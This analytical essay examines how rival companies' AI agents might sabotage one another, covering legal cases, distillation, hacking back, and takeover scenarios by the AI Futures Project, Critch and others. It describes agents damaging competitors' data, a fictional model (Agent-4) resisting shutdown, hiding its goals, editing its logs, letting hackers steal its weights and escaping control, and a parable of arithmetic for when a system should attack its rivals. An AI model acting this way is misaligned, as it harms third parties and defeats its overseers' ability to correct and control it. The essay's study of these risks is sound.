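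Ola denied everything, as did a former Ola worker whom Uber accused of creating 30 fake accounts. Uber sought $7.5 million, or about $18 for each alleged false booking. The allegations remain the claims of a competitor that had its own reasons to embarrass Ola. But the method deserves attention because it is so simple. Any member of the public could make the same bookings in Uber's app, and so could an AI agent able to open accounts and order a taxi.

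At that early stage, the judge ordered Ola, its agents and its employees to abide by its lawyer's statement that the company had made no false bookings and had no intention of making any, according to LawRato's *Uber accuses Ola of creating fake accounts to disturb business*. Ola would have to change its conduct only if it had been making false bookings, in which case it had to stop or defy the judge. Courts could use the same kind of order when nobody can prove which company's AI agent did something, though it would work on Marlow only if someone told the agent about it.

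Criminals can't take their disputes to court, so they handle them differently. eWeek quotes Yury Mashevsky, an analyst at the security company Kaspersky Lab, who found gangs writing malicious programs that destroyed rival gangs' programs and contained threats against those gangs. One network of hijacked computers changed hands three times. The adware companies did something similar, but they had names, offices and investors, and a lawsuit could get them to negotiate.

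The adware dispute is the closest historical parallel to a conflict between AI agents, because software on both sides did the damage, but people chose the targets and wrote the instructions in advance. Both companies' programs were already on users' computers, much like the shared machine in Anthropic's turf war, so neither side had to break into the other's offices or servers.

### AI developers as rivals

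AI developers' main complaint about how competitors treat them is copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also do it by opening accounts and asking huge numbers of questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

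If the accusation is true, those companies broke Anthropic's terms of service and may have saved themselves a lot of research. But Claude worked just as well afterwards, so this wasn't sabotage. It was closer to buying a competitor's product and taking it apart, except that the buyer lied about who it was.

The countermeasures could come closer to sabotage than the copying does. Blocking an account is plainly a defence. Anthropic also said it was working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. A developer could go further and put deliberate errors in its answers to suspected copiers, to try to damage their next model. But if Penrose's agent asked for 50,000 product descriptions in one night, the developer might mistake it for a copier and send it faulty ones without warning.

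OpenAI's dispute with Elon Musk's companies has led it to plan to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor, through which many programmers used them. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced the withdrawal on 28 August and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

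OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI may have acted for both reasons. The decision raised a rival's costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense, since Cursor would have to find replacement models or offer its customers fewer models.

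### Withdrawing a service and damaging one

Raising a rival's costs in this way isn't sabotage, and the Tencent dispute shows how a court distinguished the two. Both companies made QQ work less well for millions of people. Qihoo altered Tencent's product and lost in court. When Tencent refused to let QQ run alongside Qihoo's software, Qihoo sued it for abusing a dominant position, but the Supreme People's Court ruled for Tencent, finding that users had plenty of other messaging programs and that Tencent had merely been retaliating. Competing messaging services had gained active users as a result of Tencent's refusal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Tencent vs. Qihoo*.

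A company may therefore be free to withdraw its own product from a competitor even when it isn't allowed to tamper with the competitor's product. But a dominant company that withdraws something its competitors can't replace may break competition law, and the Chinese ministry made Tencent restore compatibility whether or not the law required it.

Secrecy matters as well. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it said was the most its contract allowed, and explained the decision publicly, so Cursor's customers could make other plans. Suppose OpenAI had instead secretly made its models write slightly worse code whenever a request came from Cursor. That would have been sabotage, even if it harmed Cursor less than losing the models altogether, because OpenAI would have been damaging a competitor's product while pretending to supply it.

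An AI agent could easily miss this distinction. If Marlow also supplied parts to Penrose, Marlow's agent could lawfully end the contract by giving notice. It could also keep the contract and deliver every order two days late. An agent pursuing market share might well prefer the late deliveries, because Penrose would take longer to look for another supplier.

### When the intruder is a tool

The main American law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Among other things, it punishes anyone who intentionally gets into a protected computer without authorisation and causes damage. A victim can also sue under it, as Avenue Media did. If Marlow's managers ordered their agent to change Penrose's stock records and American law applied, they would have little defence. It is much less clear how the law applies if they ordered nothing.

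Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, has produced the first federal appeals court ruling on how the law treats AI agents. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon sued because the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. She reasoned that it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

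The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed her decision in August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue a question of first impression, meaning that no earlier case had settled it. The court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so under the law the customer using it, not the assistant, "accesses" a computer. A passage of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which tell it what to do next. The judges knew that Perplexity was this closely involved but still thought that the customer was the one visiting Amazon.

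The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent to shop, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They also stressed that the ruling was narrow. It concerns one product, one website and the meaning of one word, and it came before any trial.

If other courts follow this reasoning, it will help Marlow's provider and hurt Marlow. The provider could say that Marlow was using the agent, and Marlow couldn't shift the blame to the agent. But the law also requires intent. Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas Marlow's managers had asked only for a larger market share. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at Marlow meant to get into Penrose's computer, and perhaps nobody did. Even if an agent can intend a break-in, a tool can't commit a crime, so there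 might be nobody to convict for a break-in that no one ordered.

Managers would lose much of this protection if they had seen the agent do something similar before and left it running. They would also have trouble explaining an instruction to win customers "by any means". A provider could lose its protection too. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, thinks the ruling invites courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. Past some undefined point, the provider would become the one who acts. A company that runs its own agents is in a weaker position still, because it has no customer to blame. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

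Consent creates another gap in the law. DirectRevenue claimed that computer owners had agreed to the deletion of its competitors' programs, and Perplexity could point to customers who had given its assistant their passwords. Suppose a customer gives Marlow's shopping agent access to her account at Penrose, and the agent cancels her order there because Marlow sells the same machine for less. Penrose loses the sale, but the customer may be pleased if she had asked for the lowest price.

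### Who pays when nobody gave the order

Civil claims are probably a better remedy for sabotage that nobody ordered, because Penrose could sue Marlow for negligence without proving that anyone intended the harm. Penrose would have to show that Marlow failed to take reasonable care, for example by letting the agent run unsupervised all weekend with no limit on which computers it could contact. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open, both for other agents and for Perplexity.

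Hadfield and Koh worried that a principal might escape liability because its agent had exceeded its authority. That rule developed for human agents, who can be sued themselves. Courts and legislators have shown little support for letting companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice to a passenger. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

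These rules don't make Marlow liable for everything its agent does. Penrose must still prove that the agent caused the damage, and Marlow may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. That argument was stronger before the summer of 2026. After so many publicised break-ins, a company would struggle to persuade a judge that it couldn't have foreseen one by an agent with internet access and an impossible goal.

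Liability is a weaker deterrent against covert acts because damages, like the fines in the deterrence calculation, deter only to the extent that victims can prove who was responsible. Neither a stricter standard of care nor a ban on blaming the software makes that easier to prove.

The best liability rule is also uncertain. If companies had to pay for all harm their agents caused, regardless of fault, they would supervise the agents more closely, but they would also have a stronger reason to delete incriminating logs. A duty to keep the logs for some years would reduce that temptation. It would also help innocent companies. Marlow, for example, could use its logs to show that someone else had attacked Penrose.

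### Trade secrets and competition law

Other laws cover some of what computer-misuse law misses. Trade-secret law applies if an agent takes Penrose's supplier prices or source code by improper means. It wouldn't apply to the stock records, because Marlow's agent destroyed information without taking any. It is also hard to use against distillation, because a model's answers aren't secret from the customer who receives them and American law doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper in itself. A court might still find it improper to open thousands of accounts under false names.

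Competition law can cover behaviour that involves no intrusion. The Chinese court condemned KouKou Bodyguard under a general duty to compete honestly and in good faith, which is broad enough to cover tactics legislators did not foresee. Such a rule would suit cases in which AI agents invent new tactics. Avenue Media relied on a comparable idea in American law when it accused DirectRevenue of wrongfully interfering with its business, in addition to its claim under the computer-misuse law.

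The weakness of all these laws is that they work slowly. Avenue Media said that it lost half of its users within days, and the Supreme People's Court ruled on KouKou Bodyguard more than three years after its release. A judge can issue an emergency order much sooner, but still needs to know whom to address it to and what to forbid. If Marlow's agent moved from stock records to false bookings to complaints about Penrose's safety certificates in one afternoon, an order about the stock records would arrive after the agent had made the complaints.

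Competition law might even make a fight harder to settle. Marlow's and Penrose's agents could agree to stop attacking each other, as DirectRevenue and Avenue Media did, and probably nobody would object. But agents negotiating a truce might also make a deal over prices or customers, as agents in the Vending-Bench Arena readily did, and the agreement would then be illegal. A cautious company might forbid its agent to talk to competitors at all, which would prevent truces as well as cartels.

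### Hacking back

If Penrose's agent attacks Marlow's systems in return, it breaks the same law that Marlow's agent did, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains no exception for victims. Penrose may do almost anything on its own computers, including locking the intruder out, watching what it does or feeding it false stock figures. It may not access Marlow's computers without permission, even to trace the intruder.

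Critics of this ban argue that the police are too slow and that attackers have little to fear. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but never became law, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI, and they could not have destroyed other people's data. The Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, a bill introduced in August 2025, would let the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers to seize enemy ships.

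Neither proposal would allow Penrose's agent to wreck Marlow's checkout, because the older bill protected investigating and interrupting an attack, and the newer one is about criminals abroad. They could still make such sabotage easier indirectly. If private companies could lawfully counter-attack anyone, security firms would build agents to do it, and a less scrupulous company could then obtain one. The strongest argument for keeping the ban is that companies may misidentify their attacker. A counter-attack on the apparent source of the Hugging Face break-in would have hit another victim.

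An agent might also break the ban without classifying its act as retaliation. Suppose Marlow's agent copies Penrose's customer list, and Penrose's managers have told their own agent to protect customer data. Penrose's agent finds the stolen list on Marlow's server, deletes it and the folder containing it, and records a successful clean-up. Marlow would see a competitor destroying its files, and its agent, which may have no record of the theft, would have its own reason to retaliate.

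The ban works mainly because people are afraid to break it, so it has the most effect when a person must approve any action outside the company's own network. A company can enforce that rule on its agent with technical limits rather than a written instruction. It would lose very little, because almost everything useful in the first hour of an attack, such as changing passwords and disconnecting machines, happens inside its own network.

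### The provider's off switch

The model provider can stop an agent in seconds, which no court can do. If both shops rent models from the same provider, it could suspend both agents and investigate afterwards, much as the Chinese ministry did with Tencent and Qihoo. It wouldn't have to decide who started the fight. It could also require both companies to agree to such a pause when they signed up.

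A provider first has to notice the sabotage. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with agents on its own systems, and it had far more information about them than a provider has about a customer's agent. A provider sees the text that goes in and out of its model. A command to set six numbers in a stock database to zero looks like routine maintenance unless the provider knows that the database belongs to someone else. If the agent divides the work among several accounts, or uses different models for different steps, each provider may see too little to become suspicious.

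A provider that suspends only the agent it thinks is the attacker may choose the wrong one, leaving the victim without its agent during the attack. Suspending both is fairer, but Penrose might depend on its agent to keep the website running. Marlow could exploit this by provoking a fight in the week before Christmas, if it had people ready to take over its agent's work and knew that Penrose didn't.

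The provider's control is also limited. When OpenAI ends its contract with Cursor, programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC. A determined company could likewise rent a model through an intermediary, switch to another provider, or download an open-weight model that nobody can switch off from outside. Cutting off access would therefore work best on a company that isn't trying to evade it, such as one that doesn't know its agent has misbehaved, which is the case where criminal law is weakest.

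A provider's judgment of a customer is less convincing when the two compete. OpenAI supplied Cursor, made a competing product and decided whether Cursor's new owner could be trusted. It may have judged correctly, but the arrangement gave Cursor no neutral party to appeal to. If one of Cursor's agents had damaged OpenAI's systems, or seemed to, OpenAI would have decided how to punish a rival for an attack on itself.

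## Scenarios and forecasts of conflict among AI developers and their systems

The disputes between companies so far have all involved people who could sue, negotiate or back down. Most published scenarios of conflict between AI systems are set in a future where AI does much of the developers' own research and people struggle to follow it. They usually involve AI developers rather than shops like Marlow, and they focus on whether humanity keeps control, not on market share. This makes them less useful to a retailer, but they are among the more detailed accounts of what rival companies' AI systems might do to each other.

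### Three companies a month apart

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a long scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a variation on the group's earlier *AI 2027*, in which one fictional company, OpenBrain, dominates American AI. It changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, also resists being shut down when it turns out to be misaligned, whereas in one ending of *AI 2027* it let the company switch it off.

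The story starts as a commercial race. The companies need revenue to pay for computing power, so they release agents sooner than some of their executives want. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to speed it up, and four patients die. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph also let their models reason in a form that people can't read, because this makes the models more capable. OpenBrain devotes 3% of its computing power to safety, while NeuroMorph raises its share from 4% to 9% after the deaths.

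By September 2027, Agent-4 has long-term goals of its own, which it hides while doing OpenBrain's research. It expects the company to find out, so it prepares an escape. Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's security, and it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone with enough computers can use to run a copy. The hackers take the weights to DeepCent, China's leading developer, whose model Deep-1 is also misaligned. The two models secretly join forces. To stop either from betraying the other, they form a single organisation made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both.

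In America, a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4, and Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. The government then has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly suspects Agent-4. But Agent-4 has already edited its own logs, and it points to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record, so officials can't tell which to believe. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, and later forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris.

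By then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world. It publishes its weights and offers to help governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen start using it. Some launch cyberattacks to slow American AI research, and the United States retaliates. In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

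Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10% and had hoped that a war would improve it. When the war doesn't come, they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets 50% of outer space and Agent-4 gets 25%. The White House accepts, and the three models design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal.

### Whether any of it is sabotage for profit

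Governments and the AIs' own goals drive the conflict in this story, and no one commits sabotage for a firm's profit. The American companies compete by releasing products early, learning from each other's research and merging. The drone strike badly damages Elaris, but a government orders the strike to slow a rival country. The theft of Agent-4's weights helps DeepCent, but Chinese state hackers carry it out, and OpenBrain's own model lets them in. Of the possible routes to sabotage, AIs pursuing their own goals is the one with the least evidence.

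The mutual testing comes closest to corporate sabotage. Agent-4 tries to convince a regulator that a competitor's product is dangerous, much as an agent in the Vending-Bench Arena asked the management to punish a rival for a price cut it had made first. Agent-4 does this to save itself, but OpenBrain would also have gained if the trick had worked. This step needs no superhuman ability. If officials come to rely on one developer's model to assess another's, a biased assessment would look like honest work and could cost a company far more than a weekend of false stock figures.

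The scenario also departs from the sixth condition, failure to settle, because the AIs find a bargain after the two sides exchange only a few blows. To make the bargain credible, however, the treaty requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power until the world can manufacture chips that run only Consensus-1.

The peaceful ending offers little reassurance, because the author writes that the deal could just as plausibly collapse into a world war and that he chose peace largely because it was easier to model. He also assumed that alignment was slightly easier than in the original scenario and that the American government reacted more competently, so the two main changes alone don't explain the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, finds it "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but says that similar upheavals happen quite often in the role-playing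 exercises his group runs.

Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project site pointed out weaknesses in the bargain. One argued that to make their threat believable, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to show Elara-3 the weapons they had been hiding, which Elara-3 could then try to destroy. This is Fearon's problem of private information again. The same reader asked why other countries would trust a treaty whose enforcement they didn't understand, or believe that the United States was giving up its advantage for nothing.

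Another reader thought the scenario had left out the most likely target, the factories that make AI chips. A country losing the race might destroy them even if that also slowed its own progress. A third asked whether a merger between two of the top companies would break antitrust law. In the scenario, competition between developers ends partly through mergers, so a court that blocked those mergers would leave more rivals in the race for longer.

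### Losing control without a fight

An older account ends worse, with hardly any open conflict. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a "multipolar" world, meaning one with several powerful AI-equipped actors. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for any bank or regulator to follow, and build up what Critch calls a production web that no longer needs human workers. People enjoy cheap goods for years and find it hard to show a court that anyone has harmed them. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, and humanity dies out.

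Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives them all. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one company's agent may achieve little because another company will take its place.

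The rivals in these stories mostly avoid war. In the fastest version, three automated organisations start covering the planet with factories, then collude rather than fight, dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. The nearest thing to an attack on a company comes earlier, when automated organisations run anonymous news sites that leak true but awkward facts about firms to make them more willing to do business.

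Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that have promised to answer any attack with annihilation. One country's detection system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another people make the decision. The outcome is the same because the people have orders to retaliate and the system has given them false information. This suggests that requiring human approval may not prevent escalation between companies either. Someone at Penrose who has two minutes to decide and an instruction to hit back is unlikely to discover that the apparent attack was a software bug.

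Other researchers replied that the production web assumes that agents are misaligned with their own principals. An automated chief executive that really served its shareholders, they argued, would not keep expanding production while those shareholders ran out of water. It could warn the board and seek an agreement with other firms, whose systems would presumably also act to avoid the disaster. On this view, Critch had described ordinary misalignment in many companies at once. The critics accepted that competition matters, but mainly because it tempts companies to trust poorly aligned systems with too much power.

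Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board may tell its automated executive to move faster because competitors are, and the executive may obey faithfully while making many trade-offs the board would rather have avoided. Every board might prefer a slower pace, but none can slow down alone. Small errors would also add up. An executive that acts as its board would wish in 99.99% of decisions has about a 37% chance of making 10,000 independent decisions without a lapse.

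I find the critics more persuasive about extinction than about everyday harm. A company would poison the whole world against its owners' wishes only if something had gone badly wrong inside it. Sabotaging a competitor requires much less, because the saboteur's owners may not mind.

 

Some owners should mind, though, because many investors hold shares in competing firms, as another participant in the debate pointed out. Suppose sabotage raises Marlow's value by £5 million and cuts Penrose's by £8 million. Someone who owns 1% of each company loses £30,000. An agent that maximises Marlow's share price this way would therefore harm some of Marlow's shareholders, but companies don't usually consider their shareholders' other investments.

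Competition can also make harm harder to trace. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of companies that use AI to find more effective pesticides. Competition would also push them towards pesticides whose side effects nobody could link to the company. It also counters that AI could improve such dynamics as well as worsen them, and that there is no known case of them threatening humanity's survival.

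### Attacking before the next version arrives

A more violent scenario is a battle royale among AI systems. The argument for it assumes that most advanced systems will each pursue one fixed goal without limit. A system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips can't share it with one whose goal is to fill it with pencils, so each threatens the other's survival. A developer's next model is also a threat to the current one, because it may have a slightly different goal and will take over the current model's computers. This gives the current model a reason to attack its successor, or everyone, before the upgrade.

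The timing depends on how fast the system's chance of defeating humanity grows as it gathers resources, compared with how fast the number of rival systems grows. Any of these systems might win the fight that follows humanity's defeat. If all have an equal chance in that fight, the system's overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of rival systems.

Suppose a system starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of competing systems grows by half, its overall chance after three years is 8% ÷ 3.4, or about 2.4%, so it should wait. If its chance instead grows by half each year while the number of systems doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.4%, and it should attack at once, however poor the odds. The weakest systems would then be the most reckless, and a series of failed attacks would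 come long before a successful one.

This argument does imply sabotage between developers. A system that needs more time could spread viruses that disrupt other AI companies, or provoke a rival system into a limited attack that frightens people into slowing AI development. It would do this to survive, and any benefit to its own developer's profits would be incidental.

An obvious objection is that two such systems could compromise. A maker of red paperclips and a maker of blue ones could agree to make purple ones, or to divide the universe in proportion to their strength. The argument's defenders answer that no third party could enforce the agreement. In the AI Futures Project's story, Consensus-1 solves this problem.

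The argument describes agents with fixed, unlimited goals, which companies don't appear to be using yet. Developers replace their models every few months, and no incident known by early December 2026 involved a model attacking its successor to save itself. In the peer-preservation tests, models tended to protect one another, and even the turf war between Claude agents often ended in a truce. This evidence doesn't rule out such goals in future systems.

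### Lag, attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, offer a more careful model of a first strike in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They ask whether the future will contain one dominant AI system or several, given that at least one system seeks power. In their simplest model, the first system attacks the second as soon as it can, and the attack succeeds if

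AT < LT + DT

Here AT is the time needed to prepare an attack, LT is the lag between the first system and the second, and DT is the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. If the second system is 10 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25, which is too late. If it is only three days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and the system survives.

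The pair show how to turn such guesses into a probability. For someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, they assign a chance to each possible ordering of the three times. The orderings that guarantee the leader's victory add up to 92%. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance drops to about 0.3%. The model therefore shows what follows from someone's beliefs about the three times, but provides no evidence about what the times will be.

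A larger number of rivals favours defence. A system trying to dominate must beat all the others. If it has a 90% chance against each and the outcomes are independent, it has a 59% chance of beating five rivals and a 12% chance of beating twenty. It also faces more potential attackers. Konrad's theory of sabotage predicts fewer attacks when there are many rivals. Neither result means Penrose is safe from an agent trying to harm only Penrose.

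A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead should also hesitate, because it may be behind and attack too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about their rivals' abilities. AI Impacts suggests nearly the opposite, that better information about who is ahead can reduce racing, because a competitor with no hope of winning has little reason to race. In Fearon's theory, secrecy is also a cause of war. The disagreement depends on whether rivals can bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that they can't, so uncertainty can only discourage an attack. If they can, uncertainty may prevent a deal that both sides would have liked.

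The philosophers think several systems would be safer for humanity than one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would have a 10% chance of being friendly to people, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be friendly. They concede that this advantage could disappear if a long conflict between the systems caused human casualties.

The model's biggest limitation when applied to companies is that it defines an attack as permanently disabling the victim, whereas Marlow's agent is only trying to get good results for one weekend. The model also covers only a single encounter, so it can be used to predict who would win a first strike but not whether two firms would trade smaller attacks for months.

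### A race that ends with one company

There might be no contest if one developer pulled far enough ahead. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, those few months could become a huge gap in ability. Other companies' systems might then be useless as a defence against the leader's. Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

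Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar argument about economic growth. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger stays ahead by the same proportion. After the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), growth might keep accelerating, and then an early lead would widen. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another, and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The larger is six times the size of the smaller when the smaller has grown by two thirds, and about 50 times its size when the smaller has nearly doubled. No real economy could follow this formula for long, but it shows how a leader might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

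Forethought is fairly convinced by the objection that those behind can copy technology the leader worked hard to develop. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong replied that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could learn them. That may be right about spies, but rivals could still distill any model that a company sells access to.

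Forethought's argument concerns countries, and a company would have to grow much more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. To reach 99%, a country with a quarter would have to outgrow everyone else about 300-fold, and a company with 1% nearly 10,000-fold. A company might not need that much growth if it could turn its lead into political power. In an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

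If one company does pull away, the risk of sabotage is probably highest just before it happens. A competitor that expects to be powerless next year has little to lose, and Fearon found that such shifts in power give the declining side a reason to attack. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, as some do in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

Cotra suggests two laws. One would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, which would shorten the lag between rivals. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with checks to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. The second would do more to prevent sabotage, since a law-abiding model would refuse to attack a competitor even on its developer's orders. The simpler idea of keeping several companies level could backfire,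 because a closer race leaves each less time for safety.

### Where the assumptions differ

| Account | Speed of AI progress | Rivals | Alignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Fast, over months | Three American companies and one Chinese | Elara-3 aligned, Agent-4 and Deep-2 not | Limited conflict, then a deal |
| Critch | Slow or fast | Many companies | Disputed | Loss of control, mostly without fighting |
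| Battle royale | Slow enough for rivals to appear | Many, increasing | Nearly all misaligned | Repeated attacks |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Matters less than the lag | Two or more | Power-seeking, aligned or not | First strike or stand-off |
| Forethought | Accelerating growth | One leader pulls away | Not central | Possibly no contest |

A conflict between Marlow and Penrose could happen with agents not much better than today's, given a loosely worded target and poor supervision, so it doesn't depend on these assumptions about superhuman AI. Even readers who find the AI Futures Project's story far-fetched would still need to estimate the chance of this smaller conflict separately.

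### Multiplying the conditions

A forecaster can use the six conditions to make that estimate. Suppose the forecaster gives each condition a 50% chance of holding for Marlow and Penrose at some point in the next ten years. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

The six conditions probably aren't independent. A company that gives its agent wide authority may also tend to set careless targets and not read the logs. Suppose authority still has a 50% chance, but once it holds, each of the other five conditions has an 80% chance. The chance of all six is then 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16%, about ten times the 1.6% it would be if they were independent. If each of the five has only a 20% chance when authority is missing, its overall chance is still 50%, so the whole increase comes from the conditions tending to occur together.

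Meeting one condition could also make the others less likely. Perhaps only careful firms will trust their agents with wide authority, and those firms will also supervise them closely. If each of the other conditions then has a 30% chance, the combined probability falls to about 0.1%. A forecaster who gives six separate probabilities without saying how they are connected therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

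A single act of sabotage needs only the first four conditions, so it is more likely than a conflict. With the same numbers, its chance is 6% if the conditions are independent and 26% if authority makes each of the others 80% likely. A forecast also needs a separate estimate for each route to sabotage, because a manager's order gives an agent a motive it might never develop by itself.

### From one pair of firms to a million

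Conflict can be very unlikely between any two firms and still happen often across many pairs of firms. If each pair of competitors has a one-in-100,000 chance of a conflict in a given year, a firm's managers can reasonably worry about other things, but a million such pairs would average ten conflicts a year. Five leading AI developers make only ten pairs, so at the same rate the chance of a conflict among them would be about one in 10,000 a year. Anyone who expects such a conflict soon must think that these companies are far more dangerous to each other than ordinary firms are. This is possible, since they run their most capable models without the usual filters.

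An average of ten conflicts a year could mean about ten every year, or a small chance of far more. Suppose there is a 99% chance that current agents never start such conflicts, and a 1% chance that a widely used model has a flaw that gives each pair a one-in-1,000 chance of conflict each year. The average is still ten a year, but the most likely number is zero, and there is a 1% chance of about a thousand. This second pattern is a real possibility because many companies rent the same few models, and insurers would find it much harder to cover than a steady ten a year.

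### Base rates

A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, would be a better starting point than invented numbers. One candidate is the share of security breaches that investigators trace to a competitor, but this can understate the true rate because some breaches are never solved. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 breaches and trace 50 to competitors, or 0.5%. If they identified the culprit in only 3,000 cases, competitors account for 1.7% of the solved ones. The share among the unsolved ones could be higher still, because a competitor has more to lose from exposure than a criminal gang abroad and may try harder to hide.

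Most of those 50 cases might also have been spying, which leaves the victim's systems working. If only five involved deliberate damage, the relevant share would fall by nine tenths. To turn that share into a yearly rate for each pair of firms, a forecaster would also need to know how many breaches happened and how many pairs of competitors there were. The disputes over adware, QQ and taxi bookings can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many rivalries stayed peaceful.

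The absence of any known conflict between companies' agents is weak evidence that such conflicts are rare. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If 2,000 pairs of competitors gave their agents wide authority for a year and none of them fought, the rate could still be 0.15% a year, 150 times the one in 100,000 above. Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If ten conflicts happened in a year and each had a one-in-20 chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none did.

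People have estimated the probability of some related outcomes. One participant in the debate over Critch's post put at least a 10% chance on two or more societies gradually losing control of their technology until it wiped out humanity, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single system. These are one person's judgements about extinction, and they can't be converted into a rate of sabotage between companies.

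### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast is easier to check if people agree in advance on what would count. The question "Will one AI company's agents attack another's?" is too vague. A lenient judge would have answered yes in July 2026, because one headline about the Hugging Face break-in described it as OpenAI's AI hacking a rival, even though no exchange of attacks had taken place.

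A better question might be whether, before 2030, an AI agent acting for one company will damage a competitor's systems or data and the competitor's agent will respond by damaging the first company's, with no person approving either act. It should exclude simulations, price wars and purely defensive steps such as blocking an account. It should also set a minimum level of damage, perhaps an hour's interruption or £10,000 in losses, so that a single failed login doesn't count.

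The choice of evidence matters as much as the wording. A forecasting question that required a court ruling would have missed the adware dispute and taken years to resolve in the case of Tencent and Qihoo. An independent technical investigation or an admission by both companies should also count. Because victims often learn late who attacked them, the question could allow two years after the deadline for evidence of earlier events to emerge.

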